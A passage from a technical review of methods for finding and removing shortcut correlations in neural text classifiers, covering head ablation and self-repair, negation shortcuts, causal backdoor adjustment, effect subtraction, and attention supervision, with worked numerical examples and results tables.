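As a side effect, accuracy fell by 8.3 and 13.9 points on reviews where the name had pointed to the correct label. The model had gained most of those points from the shortcut, and its accuracy with the original names barely changed. After the repair, the negative name had almost no effect, but the positive name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, possibly because the search for the circuit concentrated on the negative name.

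The remaining 6 points could come from components that had always carried part of the shortcut, or from others that took over when the label heads stopped contributing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such a takeover in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They distinguish a component's direct effect, which is what it adds directly to the model's output, from its total effect, which is how much the model's output changes when they replace the component's output and let later layers respond. Removing an important layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In one example, layer 20 contributed more after they ablated attention layer 18.

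Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for individual heads in several model families. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

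Perhaps 30% of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from other heads. Before computing its logits, a transformer divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the division scales up what remains. The rescaling matters less in a two-label classifier, because it multiplies both logits by the same factor and hardly affects which one is larger. The label heads in GPT-2 are also in the last two of 12 layers, so little of the network is left to compensate for them. Self-repair is a bigger concern for heads in the middle of a deep model, where a small change after ablation is weak evidence that a head was unimportant.

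Attention alone is a less reliable guide to which heads to ablate. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) used the concentration of attention to find three heads that seemed to carry a spurious signal from annotations on chest X-rays. Ablating all three changed about 10% of the predictions, but predictions for normal images changed at least as often as those for images with the signal. The paper concludes that more components carry the signal than attention can reveal. But the result would look the same if the signal had little influence on the predictions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which studies the tendency of language models to agree with their users, reports a head that was found only by ablation, not by measures of attention.

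### Shortcut attention and the word "not"

The clearest recent evidence that attention can carry a shortcut in larger models concerns negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "indeed" instead of "not". The shortcut is to promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not". This is the opposite of the NLI shortcut, where a model relies on "not" too much. The models had no training on a labelled task, so the shortcut comes from pretraining.

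An answer counted as correct if the model preferred it to the answer for the other prompt, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 92–97% on the prompts without negation, but only 45–58% on the negated ones. Adding "not" moved the model's preference in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs, but usually not far enough to make the model prefer the correct answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether attention was overriding it by letting the last position attend only to itself and the first token, from a chosen layer up to the top. The first token is a marker with no meaning, and inactive heads tend to attend to it. These two positions already received 64% to 80% of the attention on average, which is another reason not to read a large weight as a sign of importance. Because the restriction applies to all the later attention layers too, later heads cannot compensate for earlier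 ones, although the feed-forward layers still can.

| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With upper attention ablated | Ablated from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

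Accuracy on the negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points and changed little on the prompts without negation. These gains are somewhat optimistic because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts. The models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong.

Ablating a few layers at a time in Llama-3.1 showed where attention helps and where it harms accuracy on negated prompts. Accuracy dropped sharply without the layers around layer 14, because attention there brings a representation of the negated phrase to the last position (for "not gas", this representation promotes "solid"). Ablating the layers around layer 17 raised accuracy, and ablating much higher layers made little difference. Since the harmful attention is only a few layers above the helpful attention, anyone who ablates layers to remove a shortcut has to choose them carefully.

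Across saved versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of pretraining, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then partly recovered and levelled off. This suggests that the shortcut forms early, which fits the account in which a network learns simple associations between words first. However, these experiments cover only explicit markers such as "not" and "cannot", not words like "nobody" that matter so much in SNLI.

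## Estimating a word's causal effect and subtracting it from the prediction

Switching off the label heads removed most of the actor's-name shortcut from GPT-2, but this required finding the heads first. Other methods treat the network as a single function from text to label. They estimate how much a word by itself contributes to the correct label or to the model's output, then either train the model to match the estimate or subtract the excess from its predictions.

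### Observing a word and inserting it

Suppose a dataset contains 500 reviews of dramas, 80% of them positive, and 500 reviews of comedies, 40% of them positive. Within each genre, the percentage is the same whether or not a review names a certain actor. The actor works mostly in dramas, so the name occurs in 400 drama reviews but only 100 comedy reviews.

| | Positive dramas | Positive comedies | All positive reviews |
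|---|---|---|---|
| Name present | 320 of 400 | 40 of 100 | 360 of 500 (72%) |
| Name absent | 80 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 240 of 500 (48%) |

The overall gap is 24 percentage points, but the name makes no difference within either genre. The gap comes entirely from genre, which is a confounder.

Write $x$ for the presence or absence of the name, $y$ for the label and $z$ for the genre. The observed probability averages over genres in the proportions that occur among reviews with that value of $x$:

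$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x).$$

The do-operator, written $do(x)$, stands for an intervention that sets the feature and overrides its normal causes, as if a coin toss decided which reviews name the actor. Genre then no longer influences the name, so the average uses the genres' overall proportions:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z).$$

This is backdoor adjustment. The "backdoor" is the path from the name back to the genre and then to the label. For reviews with the name, the observed figure is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the adjusted figure is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60. The adjusted figure without the name is also 0.60, so the estimated effect of the name is zero.

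Inverse propensity weighting gives the same answer. It weights each review by one over the probability of its value of $x$ within its genre. A drama review with the name gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a comedy review with the name gets 1/0.2 = 5. Among the reviews with the name, each genre then has a total weight of 500. Positive reviews account for 400 + 200 = 600 of the combined 1,000, or 60%.

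Both calculations work only if $z$ includes every common cause of the name and the label. They also need overlap, meaning that each value of $x$ must occur in each genre. If no comedy review named the actor, the data would contain no evidence about the name's effect in comedies.

### Adjusting a classifier for a recorded confounder

Landeiro and Culotta introduced backdoor adjustment to text classification in 2016, according to *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017). In their version, $x$ is the whole text, and the goal is a classifier that still works when the relationship between the confounder and the label changes.

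*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the idea to clinical notes from two sources, UW and MIMIC. The method adds two entries to each note's features, one per source. The entry for the note's own source equals a chosen number $v$, and the other is 0. A larger $v$ lets the model attribute more of the label to the source and less to words that merely reveal the source. For a new note, the method computes a prediction under each source and averages the two, weighting each by that source's overall share of the notes. If the model gave probabilities of 0.9 for UW and 0.5 for MIMIC, and UW supplied 60% of the notes, the result would be 0.74.

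The estimate for a word is not always a causal effect. In anti-causal data, such as film reviews written to explain a rating, the text doesn't affect the label, so there is no causal effect to estimate. Subtracting the estimate from the prediction can still make the classifier more robust.

The confounder is often missing from the data. When it is missing, the 2017 paper predicts it with a separate classifier, whose mistakes carry over into the adjustment. *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding* (2022) notes that there may also be several unknown confounders at once, and tries to identify them from the training data. Other methods apply the adjustment inside the attention layer.

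### Direct and indirect effects

A word can affect an outcome both directly and indirectly. In a toxicity classifier, an identity term can raise the score directly, by its mere presence. It can also affect the score indirectly, by changing the meaning of the whole comment. In causal inference, the meaning is then called a mediator.

Let $Y_{x,m}$ be the outcome when the word has the value $x$ and the mediator has the value $m$, let $x^*$ stand for the word's absence, and let $M_x$ be the value the mediator takes under $x$. With the definitions in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022), the total effect, the natural direct effect and the total indirect effect are

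$$\text{TE}=Y_{x,M_x}-Y_{x^*,M_{x^*}},\qquad \text{NDE}=Y_{x,M_{x^*}}-Y_{x^*,M_{x^*}},$$

$$\text{TIE}=\text{TE}-\text{NDE}=Y_{x,M_x}-Y_{x,M_{x^*}}.$$

*Take its Essence, Discard its Dross!* (2024) removes the direct effect of biased words from a toxicity classifier and keeps the indirect effect. Suppose the model gives a comment a toxicity score of 2.0, a blank input 0.2, and the comment 1.5 when it can use only the identity term. The total effect is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, the direct effect is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the indirect effect is the remaining 0.5. The blank-input score cancels out, so the correction simply subtracts the word-only score from the full score.

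All three effects in this example are on a model's output. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023) also measures such effects, by inserting different word pairs into the sentences given to a trained NLI model. When the new words change the correct label, the change in the output measures their total effect. When the correct label stays the same, any change in the output is a direct effect of the wording, and a good model should show no such effect.

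Other papers estimate the effects of text in the world rather than on a model. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, separate the "isolated" effect of an attribute such as humour on readers from its "natural" effect, which also includes the effects of attributes that tend to accompany humour, such as optimism. The two kinds of effect, in the world and on a model, can differ completely. In the thousand reviews above, the name has no effect on the verdict, but a classifier trained on them could depend on it heavily.

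### Subtracting what the model predicts without the content

Qian, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Inference for Text Classification Debiasing*, train a classifier in the ordinary way and correct its output afterwards. Their method, CORSAIR, runs the trained model $f$ on the text $x$ and on two altered inputs:

- $\hat{x}$, in which every word is masked. The output shows which label the model favours when it has no text to go on.
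- $\tilde{x}$, in which only the main content words are masked. The output shows what the model infers from the remaining words.

The corrected output is

$$c(x)=f(x)-\hat\lambda f(\hat{x})-\tilde\lambda f(\tilde{x}).$$

A search on validation data picks the two factors from the range −2 to 2, once per dataset. Here is an invented case for the negative review "Dull Freeman film", with factors of 0.5 and 0.8.

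| Input | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Every word masked | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Only "Freeman" visible | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Corrected output | 1.4 − 0.25 − 0.96 = 0.19 | 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.16 = 0.39 |

The correction fixes this prediction, but if both factors were 0.5, the corrected scores would be 0.55 and 0.45, and the model would still misclassify the review.

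The example also works only if "Freeman" stays unmasked. A keyword extractor selects the content words to mask, and on average it masked about 62% of all words, leaving mostly function words and some adjectives. It might therefore well mask an actor's name, and the method would then fail to measure the name's influence.

Qian and colleagues tested CORSAIR on 11 datasets with four classifiers, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The average score rose by 7.6 points for a classifier trained with reweighted examples and by 5.2 for a small convolutional network, but by only 1.27 for RoBERTa, from 68.55 to 69.82. Much of RoBERTa's gain came from one dataset of financial news, where its score rose from 53.6 to 61.3. Its score fell slightly on two small datasets.

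These results are weak evidence about shortcuts, because the test sets were not built to break a spurious correlation. In practice, Qian and colleagues replaced the fully masked text with the average representation of all the training documents. The model's output for this average is the same whichever document is being classified, so subtracting it only lowers the scores of labels the model scores highly by default. This tends to raise macro-F1 when some categories are rare.

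They also report that the corrected predictions are less "imbalanced". But they measure imbalance by how far each prediction is from giving all categories equal probability, so a classifier that was confidently right about every document would score badly.

CORSAIR's benefit depends heavily on the tuned factors. For a classifier that already balanced its training data, average macro-F1 was 45.3 without CORSAIR and 46.7 with it, but only 44.0 with CORSAIR when the factors were not searched for. The search range includes negative factors, which would add the supposed bias instead of removing it. Applying the training loss to the corrected output eliminated the benefit, apparently because the network learned to compensate for the subtraction.

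There is better evidence for shortcuts elsewhere. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (2022) reports that correcting predictions this way improved out-of-distribution results in all its settings. The correction worked better when it removed the effect of the model itself rather than that of clues in the data. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) extends effect subtraction to language models that also process other inputs, such as images.

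### Combining adjustment with subtraction

*Debiasing NLU Models via Causal Intervention and Counterfactual Reasoning* (Tian, Cao and colleagues, 2022) applies backdoor adjustment during training, for a confounder between the sentences and their labels, and removes the direct effect of the bias at prediction time. On NLI and fact-verification tests designed to expose known biases, the method did better than earlier ones, and it kept its accuracy on ordinary test data. But backdoor adjustment averages over the confounder's values, and this confounder is unobserved, so any method of this kind has to construct a stand-in for it.

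Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a stand-in in *DINER*. Their task is to classify the sentiment of a review towards one aspect, such as the burgers in "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries". The aspect alone is a clue to the label, because over half of the aspects in two standard datasets occur with only one label. The rest of the review is also a clue, because people who praise the fries usually praise the burgers too.

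The model has three branches, which see the aspect alone ($\zeta_a$), the review alone ($\zeta_r$), and both together ($\zeta_k$). Training uses their sum:

$$L=\zeta_k+\tanh(\zeta_a)+\tanh(\zeta_r).$$

At prediction time, the method subtracts the direct effect of the aspect. With this sum, the subtraction cancels $\tanh(\zeta_a)$ and leaves only a constant in its place. The aspect-only branch captures the bias during training and is then removed from the prediction. Product of experts is similar in that a main model trains together with a deliberately biased one and then predicts alone.

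The adjustment for context is harder to recognise as backdoor adjustment. The method builds a context feature for each review from average representations in the lower layers, scales it and the review's own feature to equal length, and scores the difference between them. This formula is derived from the sum over genres through a series of approximations.

With RoBERTa as the base model, accuracy on altered test reviews rose from 75.0% to 76.5% for laptops and from 79.3% to 82.5% for restaurants. The largest gain, from 64.1% to 70.7%, was on restaurant reviews edited to reverse the sentiment towards the aspect. But multiplying the branches instead of adding them, with the same tanh, gave only 61.4% on restaurants. The causal graph does not determine how to combine the branches, and that choice affected accuracy far more than the correction did.

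### Training a classifier to match an estimated effect

Removing a feature's influence completely is sometimes too much. For example, "8/10" in a film review is a useful clue when the rest of the text is ambiguous, even if it misleads a model when the text is clearly negative. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, therefore estimate how much a feature affects the label and train the classifier to give it that much influence.

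Let $T$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and let $X$ be the rest of the text. The obvious estimate comes from training a classifier $g$, switching the feature on and off in each text, and averaging $g(X,1)-g(X,0)$. But if $g$ has learned a shortcut, the estimate includes it. A doubly robust estimate corrects this with the classifier's own errors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[g(X_i,1)-g(X_i,0)\big]+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(Y_i-g(X_i,T_i)\big),$$

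$$\alpha_i=\frac{T_i}{P(T=1\mid X_i)}-\frac{1-T_i}{1-P(T=1\mid X_i)}.$$

Suppose $g$ ignored genre in the thousand reviews and predicted 72% positive with the name and 48% without. The uncorrected estimate would be 0.24.

| Reviews | Number | Weight α | Average error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drama, name present | 400 | 1.25 | 0.80 − 0.72 = +0.08 | +40 |
| Comedy, name present | 100 | 5 | 0.40 − 0.72 = −0.32 | −160 |
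| Drama, name absent | 100 | −5 | 0.80 − 0.48 = +0.32 | −160 |
| Comedy, name absent | 400 | −1.25 | 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 | +40 |

The products add up to −240, or −0.24 per review, which cancels the false effect exactly. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right if either the classifier or the probabilities are right.

Small probabilities produce enormous weights, however, and in text they are common, since a word like "kill" hardly ever occurs in a comment about something happy. Bansal and Sharma instead train a network to output the weights directly. A result called the Riesz representation theorem implies that the correct weights minimise the average of

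$$\alpha(X,T)^2-2\,\big[\alpha(X,1)-\alpha(X,0)\big],$$

which contains no probability to divide by. In their examples, a comment with "kill" among other violent words got a weight of about 1.7, while one with "kill" in a less violent context got about 6.1.

The estimates were tested by planting a word with a known effect in CivilComments. When the true effect was 50 percentage points and only 1% of texts broke the link between the word and the rest of the comment, BERT's uncorrected estimate was off by 20 points, the estimate with explicit probabilities by 47, and the Riesz estimate by 1.4. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the Riesz estimate was off by 16 points in the same setting, so it is not dependable when so few texts break the link.

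For $m$ features with estimated effects $\tau_j$, the classifier $f$ could then minimise its usual loss $\mathcal{L}$ plus a penalty for having the wrong effect:

$$\mathcal{L}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f(X^j,1)-f(X^j,0)-\tau_j\big)^2.$$

In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma used a variant that is easier to train. They added copies of the training texts with the feature switched, and changed some labels at random so that the average effect matched the estimate. If 80% of the texts without a word are negative and the word's effect is +0.2, inserting the word and flipping a quarter of the negative labels raises the positive share from 20% to 40%. Because the flips are random, the added labels reflect the average effect but can be wrong for individual texts. The classifier therefore can't learn from them that "8/10" should count for more in ambiguous reviews.

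The results below are for numerical ratings in IMDB reviews, with BERT. The four groups are positive and negative reviews, each with and without a high rating.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Mean of four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 56.3% | 5.8% |
| Matched to the estimated effect | 89.4% | 63.4% | 15.3% |
| Matched to an effect of zero | 89.3% | 68.0% | 33.3% |
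| Group-DRO (minimises worst-group loss) | 82.3% | 73.4% | 55.6% |
| Rating deleted | 78.7% | 76.8% | 69.3% |

Bansal and Sharma emphasise that their method improves accuracy on the groups without lowering overall accuracy. But the rating alone predicts the label 90% of the time in this data, and they built the test set the same way, so a classifier that used only the rating would have beaten every method in the table on overall accuracy. Deleting the rating gave far better worst-group accuracy than their method. Setting the effect to zero also worked better than estimating it, which weakens the case for estimating it here. On a version of CivilComments where "kill" was the shortcut, the estimated effect did slightly better than zero on overall accuracy and average group accuracy, but worst-group accuracy was only about 10%.

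The estimates may be more useful for auditing data. In CivilComments, "guys" had an effect close to zero, although 58% of the comments containing it in a balanced sample were toxic. "Gay" had a larger estimated effect than "racist". Bansal and Sharma suspect biased annotators, but the estimate would be the same if comments with "gay" were more often hostile in ways the model failed to capture.

### Reweighting groups that nobody has labelled

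*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) presents the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR), which doesn't require anyone to identify the spurious feature. CCR first trains BERT as usual, but with an added penalty that makes the entries of the final feature vector vary as independently as possible. It then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer with a feature-selection term and a weighted loss.

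The selection term deletes one entry of the vector at a time and compares the outputs. It aims for entries with a high probability of being necessary and sufficient, meaning that the prediction is $y$ with the entry and something else without it. By Pearl's theorem this probability is at least

$$\max\big[0,\;P(Y_{\text{with}}=y)-P(Y_{\text{without}}=y)\big].$$

The paper prints "≠ y" in the last term, which changes the meaning. If the probability of $y$ is 0.9 with or without an entry, the entry has no effect and the correct bound is 0, but the printed formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If this is not a misprint, the term rewards a classifier for not depending on any single entry, which may still be useful but is not a search for causal features.

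Even the correct version depends on the weighted loss to separate entries that encode an actor's name from genuine evidence. Joshi and colleagues used the same probabilities with $Y$ as the correct label, whereas Zhou and Zhu estimate them from the model's output. If a model relies on names, an entry that encodes one is therefore necessary for its prediction.

To derive the weights, imagine an ideal dataset in which the $K$ values of the spurious feature are equally common within each class. Let $L_{jk}$ be the total loss on texts with class $j$ and feature value $k$, and suppose the real dataset retains a share $q_{jk}$ of them. The expected loss of the group shrinks to $q_{jk}L_{jk}$, so groups that are rare in the real data count for too little. In the real data, the probability of feature value $k$ within class $j$ is

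$$p(s_k\mid y_j)=\frac{q_{jk}}{\sum_t q_{jt}}.$$

Give every example the weight $1/\big(K\,p(s_k\mid y_j)\big)$. The group's expected loss becomes

$$\frac{\sum_t q_{jt}}{K\,q_{jk}}\;q_{jk}\,L_{jk}=\bar q_j\,L_{jk},$$

where $\bar q_j$ is the average share retained in class $j$. All the groups in a class now have the same factor, as in the ideal dataset. In MNLI, 1,521 of 68,897 entailments contain a negation word, so each gets a weight of 22.6, against 0.51 for the rest. Contradictions with a negation get 3.1. Negation then accounts for half the weight in every class and no longer predicts the label.

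Those weights require group labels, which CCR does not have. It approximates them by treating the examples that the first-stage model classifies correctly as the majority group of their class and the misclassified examples as the minority. If the model classifies 95% of a class correctly, each misclassified example gets 19 times the weight of a correct one. Texts that are misclassified because they are mislabelled or difficult get the same extra weight as texts on which a shortcut fails.

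Zhou and Zhu compared CCR with two other methods that don't use group labels. JTT trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes, and AFR retrains the last layer with extra weight on examples the model handled poorly. DFR, one of the methods that use group labels, retrains the last layer on a small labelled set. In the Yelp data, most low-rated reviews are rewritten in Hemingway's style and most high-rated ones in Shakespeare's. In the beer data, remarks on appearance tend to accompany low ratings for taste, and remarks on aroma tend to accompany high ones. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

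| Method | Group labels | CivilComments | MNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 92.6 / 57.4 | 82.4 / 67.9 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 95.4 / 90.0 |
| JTT | No | 91.1 / 69.3 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 92.1 / 85.8 | 95.5 / 90.0 |
| AFR | No | 89.8 / 68.7 | 81.4 / 73.4 | 92.1 / 85.4 | 95.1 / 92.0 |
| CCR | No | 90.0 / 70.7 | 80.7 / 75.2 | 92.6 / 88.7 | 95.3 / 93.0 |
| Group-DRO | Yes | 88.9 / 69.9 | 81.4 / 77.7 | – | – |
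| DFR | Yes | 87.2 / 70.1 | 82.1 / 74.7 | – | – |

Among methods that don't use group labels, CCR has the highest worst-group accuracy on all four datasets. On MNLI it is 2.5 points behind Group-DRO, which uses them. On CivilComments it leads the methods that use group labels by less than a point, based on a single training run, so they are close to tied.

On Yelp, the independence penalty alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%, more than either the selection term or the weights did alone. CCR worked slightly better with AFR's weighting method than with its own (89.2% against 88.7%). The causal derivation explains why reweighting can help, but the experiments give little reason to prefer CCR's weights.

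### Where the premises fail

How much a wrong premise matters depends on which effect a method is after.

| Method | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|
| Gui and Veitch; Lin and colleagues | A text's attribute on its readers |
| Bansal and Sharma, before training | A word on the label people give |
| Qian and colleagues; Tian and colleagues; DINER | A biased part of the input on the model's output |
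| Zhou and Zhu, selection term | An internal feature on the model's output |

We can easily measure a feature's effect on a model's output by changing the input and running the model again, but this does not show whether the model should use the feature. The feature's effect in the world can show that, but estimating it requires assumptions that we cannot fully check with the data.

Bansal and Sharma assume a causal graph in which the text causes the label. This suits toxicity, where annotators read a comment and then judge it. If film reviews are anti-causal, meaning that the label causes the text, the true effect of "8/10" on the label is zero, not the 53 points that they estimate with BERT. They acknowledge that their graph may not hold for IMDB.

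DINER has a different problem. It concludes that aspect and review do not interact because its graph has no arrow between them. This does not follow, since "not" and "good" interact in their effect on sentiment even though neither causes the other. The paper lists the missing interaction among its limitations.

Unobserved confounders are less of a threat when annotators receive texts at random, because nothing outside the text can then link a word to the label. Lin and colleagues count MNLI among the datasets that meet this condition, although Veitch and colleagues treat it as anti-causal. Even with random assignment, the analysis has to represent the rest of the text somehow, and whatever the representation leaves out can bias the estimate. They bound the squared bias by

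$$\sigma^2\,\nu^2\,C_Y^2\,C_D^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in predicting the outcome, $\nu^2$ is the average squared weight, and the analyst chooses $C_Y$ and $C_D$ to reflect how much the omitted information could explain. A richer representation lowers $\sigma^2$ but makes the feature itself more predictable, which raises $\nu^2$. In the thousand reviews $\nu^2$ is 6.25. If the name occurred in 495 dramas and 5 comedies instead, it would be about 101, and the bound on the bias would be four times as wide.

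At its extreme, this trade-off eliminates overlap. The full text of an email determines whether it is polite, so adjusting for the full text leaves no polite and rude emails to compare. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) found that text that reveals the treatment can produce extreme probabilities, which disrupt inverse propensity weighting. Gui and Veitch reduce each text to two numbers, the predicted outcome if it were polite and if it were rude, and adjust only for those. This keeps the information needed to remove confounding and discards information that only signals politeness. The method requires that readers perceive the tone the writer intended and that polite and rude emails still overlap on these two numbers. For "nobody" in SNLI, very little overlap remains under any method.

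Subtraction at prediction time avoids the overlap problem because it never compares groups of texts, but it assumes that a masked text is a valid counterfactual. A mostly masked text, like the one-word inputs that Gardner and colleagues used, may not show how the visible words act in a full sentence. The average embedding that Qian and colleagues use doesn't correspond to any text. Subtraction also assumes that a word contributes a separate amount to the prediction, whatever its context. If "excellent" is left visible in "An excellent film", the method subtracts the best evidence in the review.

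Replacing a word gives a more natural counterfactual than masking it, at least for an actor's name. But *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that steering a language model to change one property of a text may change others too, which would bias a simple comparison of the two versions. Controlling for the whole text to avoid this bias removes overlap again.

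## Correcting the attention itself

Subtraction at prediction time doesn't change the trained network, which still attends to tokens that are spuriously correlated with the label. Other methods change how the network is trained so that it attends to different tokens. Many of them use the word "causal" in their names or derivations, but it can mean an experiment on the model, an adjustment derived from a causal graph, or just a person's opinion about which words matter.

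### Showing the model which words matter

Attention supervision treats the attention weights as an output with a right answer. Someone marks the words that justify the label, and training penalises the model for attending to other words. *Less is More* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a restaurant review labelled "negative", which reads "this place is small and crowded but the service is quick". A model may attend to "quick", which usually indicates a good review, whereas a person would mark "crowded".

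Let $A_t$ be 1 if word $t$ has a mark and 0 if not. The target attention weights and the training loss are

$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{\lambda A_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\lambda A_s}},\qquad L=L_{\text{task}}+\mu\,L_{\text{att}},$$

where $L_{\text{att}}$ is the cross-entropy between the target weights and the model's own, and $\mu$ sets how much it counts. With $\lambda=3$, the value that Choi and colleagues used for film reviews, marking only "crowded" gives it a target of 0.67 and each of the other ten words 0.03.

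The marks show which words are relevant to the true label. Marking every text is expensive, since the IMDB training reviews contain about 5 million words. Choi and colleagues instead marked the vocabulary of 124,000 words, which they could do at no cost with a public list of sentiment words. Actors' names aren't on the list, so this supervision moves attention away from names. But for newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, they used a tool that marks people, teams and places, so the supervision moves attention towards names.

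A word list marks both "crowded" and "quick" in every review, which gives each of them a target of 0.41 here. To adapt the marks to each text, Choi and colleagues added a counterfactual test:

1. Run the model on the review and store its prediction and its representation of each word.
2. Set the attention weight of one marked word to zero and rescale the other weights to sum to 1.
3. Compute the prediction again from the stored representations, and take half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities.
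4. If the result is below 0.3, halve the word's mark.

They then double $\lambda$, retrain the model and repeat, for up to five rounds. Suppose the prediction depends on "crowded" but hardly on "quick". After one round, $\lambda A_t$ is 6 for "crowded" and still 3 for "quick", so their targets become 0.93 and 0.05.

This test is an intervention that measures the causal effect of an attention weight on the model's prediction. It does not use the correct label, so if the model classifies the review as positive because of "quick", the test will measure a large effect and leave the mark in place. A word with zero attention can also still influence the prediction, because the stored representations of neighbouring words already contain information from it.

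The first three rows of the table are for a small recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

| Training | SST (film reviews) | IMDB (film reviews) | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention supervision | 84.0% | 88.1% | 86.0% |
| Marks from a word list or name tool | 85.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Marks adjusted by the counterfactual test | 85.7% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| BERT without attention supervision | 91.7% | 94.1% | 93.3% |

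The counterfactual test added between 0.6 and 1.9 points to the gain from supervision, but this was measured on ordinary test sets, which share the training data's correlations. The closest to an out-of-distribution test was a set of about 500 paraphrases per dataset, generated by a program to fool a similar network. On the SST paraphrases, accuracy was 49.7% with the full method and 47.8% without supervision, a difference of about nine sentences.

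Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, used stronger tests and made human attention do two jobs: finding the shortcut tokens and supervising the model. To find the tokens, they compute how strongly token $t$ and label $y$ go together,

$$p(t,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid t)}{p(y)},$$

with the probabilities taken from total attention weights instead of word counts. They do this once with the model's attention and once with human attention, and rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1. If $I_n$ is a token's score from the model and $I_h$ its score from human attention, its shortcut degree is $(I_n-I_h)/I_n$. A token with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 has a shortcut degree of 0.75.

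The formula compares two correlations, without any experiment, and assumes that people pay little attention to shortcut words. The human attention scores come from E-Z Reader, a computer model of eye movements that simulates how long a reader would look at each word. These times depend mostly on a word's length, frequency and predictability, not on the classification task. A short, common word like "not" would therefore tend to get a low human score even when it decides the label, and the method could mistake it for a shortcut.

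Ren and Xiong then train a second copy of the model to match the first copy's predictions, a technique called distillation. They soften those predictions more for texts with many shortcut tokens, by dividing the scores by a larger number before the softmax. If "entailment" scores 2 points more than the only alternative, its probability is 88% without softening and 73% after dividing by 2. The second copy also has an extra attention layer on top, which learns to match the simulated gaze times.

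With BERT, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.1% on HANS, from 84.2% to 84.7% on MNLI, and from 23.2% to 52.7% on the PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases. Most of the gain on HANS came from the extra softening for shortcut texts. Without it, accuracy was 64.2%, whereas without the attention loss it was still 68.9%. Ren and Xiong's results are good evidence for making a model less confident on suspicious examples, but only modest evidence for correcting its attention.

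### When the supervision is biased too

Marks and gaze times can have biases of their own, and attention supervision can make a classifier less accurate, especially in specialised fields. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *De-biased Attention Supervision for Text Classification with Causality*, use a causal graph to trace this problem to two biases:

- **Label bias** comes from how the labels are distributed in the dataset. They correct it with backdoor adjustment.
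- **Word bias** comes from differences in where words occur. Some words occur with many labels, and others with only one. They correct it by subtracting the word's direct causal effect.

In the one-layer theory, attention ends up selecting words that occur with only one label. In a legal dataset, for example, the name of a town might occur only in fraud cases. The name would then identify the charge in the training data without being evidence of fraud, and supervision that rewarded attention to it would make the classifier rely on it more. Subtracting the name's direct effect is meant to prevent this.

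This method has the clearest causal derivation of those that supervise attention, because it starts from a graph and uses the same two corrections that other methods apply to a classifier's output. On a medical and a legal dataset, it improved classification accuracy and made the attention more coherent. Those results fit the causal explanation, but better supervision could also make attention more coherent for reasons that have little to do with shortcuts. Only a test in which the words' associations change would distinguish the two explanations.

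### Training next to a biased model

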